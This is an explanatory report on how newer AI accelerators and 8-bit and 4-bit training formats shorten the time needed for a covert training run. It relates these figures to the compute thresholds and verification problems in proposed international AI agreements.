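# How Faster AI Chips and Low-Precision Arithmetic Shorten Covert Training Runs

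## Training runs, chips and the limits in proposed agreements

A covert training run is the secret training of an AI model, on chips that a state has not declared, beyond the size an international agreement allows. No such agreement is in force, but researchers and campaign groups have proposed drafts since 2023. Most of these would limit the amount of computation used in training, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit which holds that superhuman AI built under present conditions would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a treaty text for a coalition led by the US and China. They acknowledge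 that the political will for it does not exist yet.

A state that meant to cheat on such a treaty would need a stock of AI chips and enough time to run them. The time needed depends on how fast the chips calculate. Each generation of chips is faster than the one before, and a given chip is faster when it works with shorter, less precise numbers.

### Training runs and FLOP

Current AI models are neural networks. Each consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is noise. Training software feeds the network examples, measures how wrong each output is, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises parameters in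 this or a similar way. They separate pre-training, the first stage on broad data, from post-training, the later stages that adapt a model to particular uses. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement would also count as post-training. They include such training because by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had been trained with more computation than the draft would permit, and anyone can download many of them.

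Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part. These calculations are called floating-point operations, and the size of a training run is the total number of them, abbreviated FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute the same way. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two easily confused abbreviations, since an agreement can limit either quantity. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. It estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars.

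Limits are set on FLOP because the count is available before training. Limiting what a model can do would make more sense, but MIRI points out that developers learn a model's abilities only after training it, when it may be too late. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that the FLOP count rises roughly in step with capability and that outsiders can check it. They also note that it rises with cost, so a limit falls mainly on the developers with the most money.

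Training FLOP is only loosely linked to capability, and the link is probably getting looser. Erben and colleagues note that developers now get more of their gains from computation outside pre-training, for example by letting a model reason at length before it answers. Better algorithms and data also yield more capability from each operation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, which is why their draft restricts AI research as well as training. If that trend continued, a fixed FLOP limit would allow more capable models every year, even if chips got no faster. Faster hardware is a separate problem because it shortens a training run without changing its FLOP count.

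### How long a run takes

Developers train large models on accelerators, which are processors built for the matrix arithmetic that neural networks use. Draft agreements usually use the H100, from the US company Nvidia, as the reference chip. Its datasheet gives a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) for 16-bit numbers.

The number format, or precision, determines how many bits a chip uses to store each number. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits. FP8 uses eight, which makes each number less precise but halves the data the chip has to move and allows simpler circuits. On the H100, this doubles the peak speed. The doubling is implicit in the MIRI draft, which rates the chip by total processing performance (TPP), its peak speed in TFLOP/s multiplied by the bits per number. The H100's TPP is 15,824, which corresponds to 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,978 TFLOP/s at 8 bits.

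No real training run sustains a chip's peak speed. Arithmetic units often sit idle because memory can't supply them with numbers fast enough, a problem Al Ramiah and colleagues call the memory wall. Chips in a cluster must also exchange results constantly, and a slow connection delays all of them. Utilisation is the share of peak speed left after these losses. Scher and colleagues assume 50% and describe their parameters as "realistic but optimistic". In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumes 60% for the A100, the H100's predecessor, and calls the figure anecdotal. He then multiplies his totals by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster failures, which makes his effective utilisation 40%. These figures are assumptions, so any estimate of a covert run's length that relies on them is uncertain too.

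With these quantities the length of a run is simple arithmetic. One chip performs its peak speed times its utilisation in operations each second. Multiply by the number of chips for the whole cluster, and by the 86,400 seconds in a day for its daily output. Dividing the size of the run by that output gives the number of days:

**days = FLOP / (chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)**

Scher and colleagues calculate how long training runs would take on 16 H100s, the most their draft agreement would let people keep outside monitored sites. Such a set cost about $500,000 in 2025. In FP8 at 50% utilisation, the 16 chips perform 16 × 1.978 × 10^15 × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10^16, operations per second, which is 1.37 × 10^21 per day. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in 731 days, or about two years.

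The result depends a good deal on the inputs. If utilisation drops to 30%, the same chips take 12 days and 3.3 years. In a 16-bit format at the original 50%, they take 15 days and four years. Sixteen A100s, which have no FP8 mode and peak at 312 TFLOP/s, would need almost 13 years to reach 10^24. Moving forward one chip generation and down one step in precision cuts that to two years.

The length of a run also depends on the number of chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,700 H100-days on these assumptions, so 160 chips would finish it in 73 days and 1,600 in about a week. These estimates hold only if utilisation stays the same as the cluster grows, which requires fast connections between the chips. The formula also does not account for whether the model fits in the chips' memory, so for small clusters it gives a lower bound on the time.

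### Where the proposals draw the line

Proposals differ by several orders of magnitude on how large a training run should be allowed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Four focus mainly on verification methods and set no threshold. The other four set thresholds between 10^22 and 10^27 FLOP. Some of these thresholds mark where a ban begins, while others only trigger monitoring, licensing or reporting. The four proposals with thresholds are the texts by Scher and by Al Ramiah, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised in 2025), and *A Narrow Path* by Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The table adds an earlier draft, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

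| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Lesser duties above | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP (safeguards) | none listed |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) | clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none listed | none listed |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (registration and reporting) | ban above 10^20 FLOP/s; oversight from 10^18 |
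| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | ban above 10^19 FLOP/s; licence from 10^17 |

Two of these entries need qualification. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 as a ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, who mention it as an example of a ceiling that would trigger "higher scrutiny". A ban does fit their paper's stated purpose of halting runs above a threshold. Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s applies to running a finished model, so it doesn't directly limit training clusters. His lower figure, 10^18 FLOP/s, does apply to clusters. Anyone with connected hardware capable of that speed would need regular permission from a remote overseer to keep computing.

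Other schemes fall within the same range. Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty proposal by Tolga Bilge that would reserve runs above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban those above 2.5 × 10^25. Domestic rules have mostly started at higher thresholds and imposed lighter requirements. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

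The proposed limits range from 10^24 to 10^27, and the proposals differ more over caution than over facts. MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, so it would set the limit below what was used to train the models of the time. It also expected a year or two of algorithmic progress before any treaty took effect. Aguirre set the limit above any training run up to that time, as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and would let the parties lower it later.

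A ban with a lower compute threshold stops more models but is harder to police, because the smallest banned runs need fewer chips. On the assumptions used above, a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days takes about 117 H100s, while a run of 10^27 FLOP in the same time takes 117,000, which is an industrial site. MIRI observes that large clusters are much easier to notice, but says it gave this consideration little weight.

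### Time to finish and time to find

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research assumes that states which agree to limit AI will need to check on one another. Inspectors can count and watch the chips that a state declares, but a covert run uses undeclared ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges it very likely that the parties to an agreement would know about large clusters, and identifies small secret data centres as the remaining danger.

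An agreement can hold even if a covert run is possible, provided the run takes longer than other states need to find and stop it. Scher and colleagues discuss this comparison in terms of breakout time, a nuclear arms control term for how quickly a state could reach the forbidden result once it decided to try. They admit that their draft may leave that time too short because it allows AI chips to remain in existence. Dismantling the chips and the factories might extend it to a decade or more, but the world would lose the use of existing AI.

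The two years in the 16-chip example are therefore a fairly weak margin of safety. MIRI says that a run of 730 days would be unprecedentedly long and "might be detected", but it doubts that anyone can reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. The margin also applies only to a party that stays within the permitted cluster size. A state with 1,600 hidden H100s, which would already violate the cluster limit, could finish the same run in about a week.

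The MIRI draft sets its cluster limit in H100-equivalents, so a chip with three times the H100's rating counts as three, and a legal unmonitored cluster gains little from faster chips. A cheat gains a lot, because the same number of hidden chips finishes the run sooner, or a smaller number finishes it in the same time. Inspections and intelligence work do not speed up to match. Using fewer chips also makes the search harder, because smaller sites give an observer less to see. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the detection of hidden capacity to fail before any other part of a verification regime as violations require less hardware. Aguirre, whose limits are a thousand times looser than MIRI's, likewise expects compute caps to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper.

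## Speed per chip from the A100 to Rubin at one number format

A new accelerator can be faster because the hardware improved or because it uses shorter numbers, and manufacturers' headline comparisons usually mix the two. Comparing chips in BF16 isolates the gain from better hardware, since every generation from the A100 onwards supports that 16-bit format.

From the A100 on, a feature called structured sparsity lets a chip skip half the values in a matrix if two in every four are zero, and manufacturers often print the doubled speed. *Vera Rubin*, an analysis by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that programmers largely ignored the feature because forcing values to zero reduces accuracy. The speeds below exclude it. For the B200 and B300, NVIDIA lists 36,000 TFLOP/s with sparsity for a server of eight chips, or 2,250 per chip without it. For the H100,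 NVIDIA (2022) gave a preliminary 1,000 TFLOP/s at launch, and the final figure was 989.

| Chip | First shipped | Peak BF16 speed (TFLOP/s) | Manufacturing process | Transistors (billion) | TFLOP/s per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | TSMC 7 nm | 54.2 | 5.8 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | TSMC 4N | 80 | 12.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | TSMC 4NP | 208 | 10.8 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | TSMC 4NP | 208 | 10.8 |
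| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | TSMC 3 nm | 336 | 11.9 |

TSMC is the Taiwanese company that manufactures all five. Its 4N and 4NP processes belong to the 4 nm class.

Peak 16-bit speed per chip rose 12.8-fold in the six years from the A100 to Rubin. At 50% utilisation, 16 Rubins would finish a 16-bit training run of 10^24 FLOP in one year, while 16 A100s would take almost 13 years.

Rubin is on the market, though its specifications are still marked preliminary. NVIDIA describes its 72-chip rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as in full production. The platform brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Ian Buck, an NVIDIA vice-president, put shipments at more than 1,000 racks a month. That is at least 72,000 Rubins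 a month.

Supply is still constrained. EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) reports that the bank Nomura cut its estimate for 2026 by 19%, to 1.63 million Rubin-family chips. At Buck's minimum of 72,000 a month, that total would take almost two years, so either the real rate is well above the minimum or Nomura counts chips at an earlier stage of production. For a verifier, the date matters more than the exact volume, because a stock that a state assembled before mid-2026 should contain no Rubins.

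### Where the speed comes from

These processors consist of many copies of one block, the streaming multiprocessor (SM). Each SM contains matrix units, which multiply small grids of numbers and add up the results in a single instruction. Peak speed is the number of SMs, times the multiply-adds each performs per clock cycle, times cycles per second, times two, because a multiply-add counts as two operations.

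| Chip | SMs | 16-bit multiply-adds per SM per cycle | Implied clock (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 108 | 1,024 | 1.41 |
| H100 | 132 | 2,048 | 1.83 |
| B200 (rack version) | 160 | 4,096 | 1.91 |
| Rubin | 224 | 4,096 | 2.18 |

The clock column is calculated from the other two columns and the rated peak. The B200's clock is based on a peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, which is the speed of the version in 72-chip racks and about a tenth faster than the version in eight-chip servers. Chu and colleagues give Rubin a clock of 2.38 GHz, which would imply almost 4,400 TFLOP/s, so the official 4,000 looks slightly conservative.

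Over the whole period, the number of SMs doubled, the work each SM did per cycle quadrupled, and the clock became about 1.5 times faster, though these gains came at different times. NVIDIA attributes the H100's gain over the A100 to 22% more SMs, twice the work per SM per cycle, and a clock about 1.3 times faster, which multiply to a 3.2-fold gain. TSMC's newer process made these improvements possible on a slightly smaller piece of silicon by fitting about 50% more transistors into each square millimetre.

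The B200 could not gain many transistors from a denser manufacturing process, because its process, 4NP, is closely related to the H100's 4N. Its designers instead put two pieces of silicon, or dies, into one package and joined them with a 10-terabyte-per-second link, so that software treats them as a single chip. NVIDIA describes each die as reticle-sized, meaning about as large as a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, so a single die could hardly have grown further. The transistor count rose 2.6-fold, from 80 billion to 208 billion, but the count per die rose only from 80 billion to 104 billion.

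The B300 is no faster than its predecessor at 16 bits. Its designers raised 4-bit speed by 50% and cut the speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use, from 296 to 10 TFLOP/s per eight-chip server. They seem to have shifted chip space from scientific computing to AI.

Rubin kept the two-die layout and moved to a 3 nm process, which raised the transistor count to 168 billion per die. Its matrix units doubled in width for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers but stayed the same for 16-bit ones. Rubin is therefore only 1.6 times as fast as the rack version of the B200 in 16-bit arithmetic, but 3.5 times as fast in the shorter formats. Chu and colleagues interpret this as a bet that most training will move away from 16-bit arithmetic.

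More transistors switching faster also need more electricity. The power limit per chip rose from 400 watts for the A100 to as much as 2,300 watts for Rubin, and the later chips could not have reached the clock speeds in the table without that increase.

### Speed per unit of silicon

Part of the 13-fold rise in speed comes simply from chips being much bigger in 2026 than in 2020. Rubin has 6.2 times as many transistors as the A100 and is about twice as fast per transistor. That doubling was complete by 2022, and the H100 still has the highest 16-bit speed per transistor of the five chips. Later designs used much of their growth for arithmetic in shorter number formats and for other functions that a 16-bit comparison does not measure.

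The improvement is larger when measured per unit of die area. NVIDIA (2020) gives the A100's die area as 826 square millimetres, so the chip delivers 0.38 TFLOP/s per square millimetre. The H100 reached 1.21. NVIDIA has not published areas for the later dies, but if each of Rubin's two main dies is as large as the A100's, Rubin reaches about 2.4, which is 6.4 times the A100's figure. The true figure is a little lower because Rubin also has small extra dies for its external connections. The second main die therefore accounts for a factor of two in Rubin's speedup per chip, and denser transistors, wider matrix units and faster clocks account for the rest.

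The distinction matters when estimating a hidden stock from the output of chip factories. The silicon for 1,000 A100s makes at most about 500 Rubins, whose combined 16-bit speed is 6.4 times that of the A100s. Someone who assumed it made 1,000 Rubins, each 13 times as fast as an A100, would overestimate the stock's speed by a factor of two.

### The long-run trend

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, has measured how quickly accelerators improve. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) found that 16-bit speed rose by 36% a year and attributed the rise to growing transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialised for AI. The institute's database now covers more than 170 accelerators.

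An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), explains the method in more detail. It fitted an exponential trend to the datasheet speeds of 47 accelerators used in notable machine learning experiments between 2010 and 2023. Speed in FP32, a 32-bit format, doubled every 2.3 years. Refitting the trend to 1,000 random resamples of the data gave a range of 2.1 to 2.6 years. The study had 16-bit matrix-unit speeds for only eight chips and published no growth rate for them, so the 36% figure depends on the later, larger dataset.

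When Epoch AI launched the database, it gave a third figure of about 20% a year for growth in raw operations per second, with matrix units and shorter formats adding to that. Rahman also counts those two separately from the trend, so they do not explain why the figures differ. The 20% figure may cover only ordinary arithmetic units, but the announcement does not define it precisely enough to tell.

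Speed across the five chips above grew faster than the trend of 36% a year. It rose 12.8-fold in six years, or 53% a year, compared with 6.3-fold at the trend rate. Growth slowed from 78% a year between the A100 and the H100 to 51% between the H100 and the B200 and 33% between the B200 and Rubin. The earlier step from the V100 of 2017 to the A100 was 2.5-fold in three years, or almost exactly 36% a year. These rates use whole calendar years, and moving a launch by six months would change any of them noticeably.

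Speed per die, by contrast, rose about 6.4-fold between 2020 and 2026, almost the same as the trend. The match is partly luck, since Epoch AI's data include many chips besides one company's best, but it suggests that the flagships pulled ahead mainly because their packages got bigger. Extrapolating the 36% trend from the A100 would have put the best chip of 2026 at about half its real speed. The latest step is slightly below trend because the designers focused on shorter formats, so a forecast based only on 16-bit speed will now miss most of what a new generation adds.

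### How much of the peak a training run can use

Epoch AI's 2023 study found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, had doubled about every four years, much more slowly than computing speed. On that evidence, each generation of chips should lose a larger share of its peak speed to the memory wall than the last.

At 16 bits, Rubin must perform roughly as many operations on each byte it reads to stay busy as the first A100 did in 2020. That A100 read 1.56 terabytes per second and needed about 200 operations per byte. The H100 needed about 295, and the B200 about 280. NVIDIA lists Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second in its eight-chip server specification and 19.2 in its rack specification, so Rubin needs 180 to 210. Chu and colleagues had predicted the lower bandwidth for early shipments because memory suppliers were struggling to reach the target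 speed.

Other parts of the chip have improved more slowly than the matrix units. Most current language models contain attention layers, which weigh every piece of the input against the others and require many exponentials, calculated by circuits outside the matrix units. According to NVIDIA, the H100's generation calculates 4.5 trillion exponentials per second and the B200 calculates 5 trillion, an 11% rise, while matrix speed more than doubled. If a tenth of the running time on an H100 goes to work that gets no faster, making the rest 2.5 times faster speeds up the whole run only 2.2-fold. The B300 calculates 10.7 trillion exponentials per second, so it can train faster than a B200 even though their 16-bit peaks are identical.

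Links between chips are the larger constraint once a run needs more than a handful of chips. Nvidia's NVLink carried 600 gigabytes per second per chip on the A100, 900 on the H100 and 1,800 on the B200. For Rubin, the specifications range from 3,000 to 3,600. Link speed has therefore risen five- to six-fold from the A100 to Rubin while computing speed has risen 13-fold, so a Rubin has to do more than twice as much arithmetic per byte exchanged as an A100 did. Nearly all of that increase came with the H100.

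NVLink also connects only a limited number of chips, typically eight in A100 and H100 servers. Data leaving the server travelled over slower, ordinary data-centre networks. Inside an eight-chip B200 server, the links carry a combined 14.4 terabytes per second, while the server's connection to the outside carries 0.8, or one eighteenth as much. Developers therefore try to keep the parts of a model that exchange the most data within one group of fast-connected chips, but a large model soon outgrows a group of eight. Chu and colleagues note that most B200s and B300s went into racks that connect 72 chips at full NVLink speed. Rubin comes in both eight-chip servers and 72-chip racks.

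The effect can be large even when the chips stay the same. At the H100's launch, NVIDIA compared clusters joined by a conventional network with clusters in which NVLink connected up to 256 chips, and projected that the NVLink clusters would be up to three times as fast on some workloads. NVIDIA chose the workloads and was projecting the performance of its own product, so three is best read as an upper limit. One of the workloads was a mixture-of-experts model, a common design that sends each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks, often on different chips, and so generates heavy traffic between them.

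Epoch AI's 2023 study, drawing on earlier estimates, put utilisation in training between 20% and 70%, depending on the model and how developers divide it among chips. A Rubin delivers 800 TFLOP/s at 20% utilisation, and an H100 delivers 692 at 70%. Poor connections between chips could therefore cancel almost all of the Rubin's fourfold advantage. An inspector who knows only which chips a state has hidden can calculate the shortest time a run could take, but needs to know how the chips are connected to estimate the likely time.

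## Training in 8-bit and 4-bit number formats

A covert run gains from Rubin's fast 8-bit and 4-bit units only if a model trained with such short numbers still performs well. Shorter numbers are rounded more coarsely, and the errors from one training step feed into the next. Developers have trained large models in 8-bit arithmetic since 2024. Nvidia demonstrated 4-bit training over a long run in 2025 and released two large models trained that way in 2026. Those models score well, but 4-bit arithmetic has so far saved much less computing time than one would expect from the chips' peak speeds.

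### Why fewer bits run faster

The wiring that feeds a matrix unit carries a fixed number of bits per clock cycle, so halving the bits in each number doubles how many numbers arrive per cycle. The same applies to memory traffic, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) of the chipmaker AMD point out in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*.

The multiplying circuits shrink as well. They multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other, as in long multiplication on paper. A BF16 number has eight significant binary digits, so one multiplication takes 64 single-digit products. The more precise 8-bit format has four significant digits and needs 16 products, and the 4-bit format has two and needs four. The adders that sum the multipliers' outputs don't shrink in proportion. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, accumulate those outputs in 32-bit arithmetic whatever the input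 format.

Chips are often designed to double their speed with each halving of the bits, but some depart from this pattern. The B200 runs FP4 twice as fast as FP8, while the B300 runs FP4 three times as fast as FP8. Rubin runs FP8 more than four times as fast as BF16.

### What each format can represent

In a floating-point number, one bit gives the sign, the exponent bits select a power of two, and the fraction bits select a point between that power and the next. More exponent bits widen the range, and more fraction bits make the steps finer. FP8 has two variants, E4M3, with four exponent bits and three fraction bits, and E5M2, with five and two. FP4 is E2M1, with two exponent bits and one fraction bit.

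| Format | Sign, exponent, fraction bits | Largest value | Smallest non-zero value | Worst rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 9 × 10^-41 | 0.4% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 6% |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 0.000015 | 11% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 20% |

The last column leaves out the very bottom of each range, where errors grow until values round to zero.

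FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. The numbers in a neural network rarely fit this range, so training software divides them by a scale factor first and multiplies by the same factor afterwards. It gives each small block of numbers its own factor, because if a whole matrix shared one, a single large entry would make most of the others round to zero.

Two 4-bit schemes are in use. MXFP4, an industry standard, gives each block of 32 numbers a scale factor that must be a power of two. NVFP4, Nvidia's own scheme, uses blocks of 16 and stores each scale factor as an E4M3 number, which can also take values between the powers of two. NVFP4 also adds one 32-bit scale factor for the whole matrix. Each NVFP4 number takes 4.5 bits, including its share of the block's scale factor.

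### One block in NVFP4

Nvidia gives the exact procedure in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Suppose the largest number in a matrix is 10.5. The software first calculates a matrix-wide factor of 6 × 448 / 10.5 = 256, where 6 and 448 are the largest FP4 and E4M3 values. A block whose largest number is 1.3 needs a scale factor of 1.3 / 6, or about 0.2167, to map 1.3 onto 6. The software multiplies this scale factor by 256 to get about 55.5, then rounds to 56, the nearest E4M3 number. The block's actual scale factor is therefore 56 / 256 = 0.21875.

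The software divides each number in the block by 0.21875 and rounds to the nearest FP4 value. Six of the 16 numbers might come out like this:

| Original | After division | FP4 value | Recovered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 5.94 | 6 | 1.313 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 4.11 | 4 | 0.875 | 3% |
| −0.55 | −2.51 | −3 | −0.656 | 19% |
| 0.30 | 1.37 | 1.5 | 0.328 | 9% |
| 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.109 | 9% |
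| −0.04 | −0.18 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The largest number keeps almost exactly its original value, and the smallest rounds to zero. MXFP4 would need a scale factor of 0.25, the next power of two up, and even the largest number would come back as 1.5, 15% too high.

Errors of this size are tolerable because each entry in a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, so errors in random directions mostly cancel. Much of a 4-bit training recipe is meant to prevent errors that all point the same way, because those add up.

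### A 4-bit training recipe

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the network makes predictions, and a backward pass, which uses the errors to calculate a correction for each parameter, called a gradient. Most of the computation happens in linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of parameters, also called weights. Each linear layer needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Nvidia's recipe uses NVFP4 for the inputs to all three and 16 or 32 bits for the results. The software also keeps a 32-bit master copy of every parameter, because a typical update is far too small to register in FP4.

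The first step is block scaling. Nvidia groups the weights into square blocks of 16 by 16 because the backward pass transposes the weight matrix. Blocks that run along the rows would round the same weights differently in the forward and backward passes, and the gradients would then belong to a slightly different network from the one that made the predictions. With square blocks, both passes use the same rounded weights. Other inputs keep the finer blocks of 16 values.

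The second step deals with outliers, the occasional huge values that inflate a block's scale factor. A Hadamard transform replaces a group of numbers with scaled sums and differences of them, which spreads an outlier over the whole group. For example, it turns 12, 1, 0 and −1 into 6, 6, 7 and 5, and the smaller maximum allows a finer scale for the block. The software transforms both matrices before multiplying them, and the two transforms cancel in the product. Nvidia applies the transform to groups of 16 numbers, with random sign flips, and only in the multiplication that produces the weight gradients. In tests on a small model, using it in the other two multiplications made the results worse.

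The software then applies stochastic rounding to the gradients. It rounds a scaled value of 2.25 up to 3 a quarter of the time and down to 2 otherwise, so the average stays at 2.25. Ordinary rounding would give 2 every time. Nvidia found stochastic rounding essential for gradients but harmful in the forward pass, where the extra noise made training diverge, with the loss (the model's average prediction error) rising instead of falling.

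Training diverged when Nvidia put every linear layer in FP4, and the last few layers caused the problem. The recipe therefore keeps about 15% of the linear layers in BF16 or FP8, most of them at the end of the network. Attention calculations, normalisation and the tables that turn text into numbers also stay in higher precision.

These exceptions take up a good deal of time. If 16% of the matrix work runs in BF16 and the rest runs four times as fast, the whole runs only 2.7 times as fast as it would entirely in BF16. Running the sensitive layers in FP8 instead raises the speedup to 3.4 times. The choice matters even more on Rubin, where FP4 is almost nine times as fast as BF16. There, the work runs 3.9 times as fast with those layers in BF16 and 7.5 times as fast with them in FP8.

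As an optional last step, developers can switch back to BF16 near the end of a run, shortly before they start shrinking the parameter updates so that the model can settle. Rounding errors do the most damage while the updates are shrinking, and the switch can remove that damage. Most of it comes from the forward pass, so switching only that pass removes most of the damage and uses BF16 for about 6% of the run's computation.

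### NVFP4 against FP8 over 10 trillion tokens

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in FP8 in 2024. Wang and colleagues note that this showed 8-bit formats were viable for the largest models. The FP8 recipe is simpler than the 4-bit one. Nvidia's version scales weights in blocks of 128 by 128, uses E4M3 throughout and keeps only the first block of layers and the last two in BF16. By September 2025, Nvidia described FP8 training as widely adopted and used it as the baseline for its 4-bit test.

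For that test, Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters twice on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments), once in FP8 and once in NVFP4. Under a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Each run therefore took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training.

The NVFP4 model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. Switching to BF16 for the last 18% of the run closed the gap, and switching only the forward pass cut it to 0.5%. The test scores, in per cent, are for the model that stayed in NVFP4 to the end:

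| Tests | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| Mathematics | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| Multilingual | 77.9 | 80.2 |
| Common sense | 77.3 | 76.8 |
| Coding | 59.5 | 56.7 |

On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the models scored 62.62% and 62.58%. The exception was coding, where the NVFP4 model did worse on both tests. Nvidia suspected noise, since one of the two scores had dropped at the last measurement.

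Later evidence makes that explanation plausible. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller models three times each with Nvidia's recipe. Coding scores varied by about 6% of their value between identical runs. The NVFP4 model's coding deficit is about 5%, so it could be chance. Its lead on the multilingual tests may also be chance.

### Better recipes and released models

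Agrusa and colleagues, who include Nvidia staff, mainly wanted to know which parts of the competing 4-bit recipes matter. They compared recipes on a conventional 8-billion-parameter model and on a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, in runs of up to one trillion tokens. Their combined recipe, Mosaic, returns to narrow blocks for the weights, uses larger Hadamard transforms and replaces stochastic rounding with a less noisy method that is also right on average. For many blocks, it also tries two scale factors and keeps the better one.

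Mosaic's final loss was less than 1.2% above BF16's on the 8-billion-parameter model and less than 0.81% above it on the mixture-of-experts model. These gaps are 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with Nvidia's 2025 recipe. Test scores hardly changed, and most differences between the two recipes were within the noise. Even Mosaic diverged on the 8-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens when every layer was in 4 bits.

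The ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often led early on. A developer therefore can't reliably choose a recipe from short trials, which matters to a state that wants to hide its tests as well as its training run. Agrusa and colleagues caution that they have not shown their results hold for larger production runs, for post-training or for other 4-bit formats. Their largest run used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a twentieth of the MIRI draft's limit.

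Two models that anyone can download fill part of that gap. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, of which about 12 billion are active for each token. Nvidia used its NVFP4 recipe for the whole pretraining run, which covered 25 trillion tokens and took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a larger model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. That run took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and Nvidia believes it is the largest stable 4-bit run so far. Pretraining mainly in 4-bit has therefore produced competitive models with more compute than the lowest proposed ban would allow, though not above 10^25 FLOP. The model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) starts from the weights of Nemotron 3 Super.

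Both runs kept the last 15% of the network and several other kinds of layer in higher precision. For Super, Nvidia also tested switching to 8 bits late in training. This lowered the loss but did not improve the test scores, so it stayed with NVFP4. However, by the end of training, 7% of Super's parameters were receiving gradients of exactly zero, and Nvidia thinks 4-bit rounding contributed to this.

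Ultra's training diverged twice. Engineers traced the first divergence, after about 8 trillion tokens, to a shortcut in how they added up gradients, which was unrelated to FP4. They never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 did not fix it, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic wasn't responsible. They went back to an earlier checkpoint, shrank the updates sooner than planned and ended the run at 20 trillion tokens.

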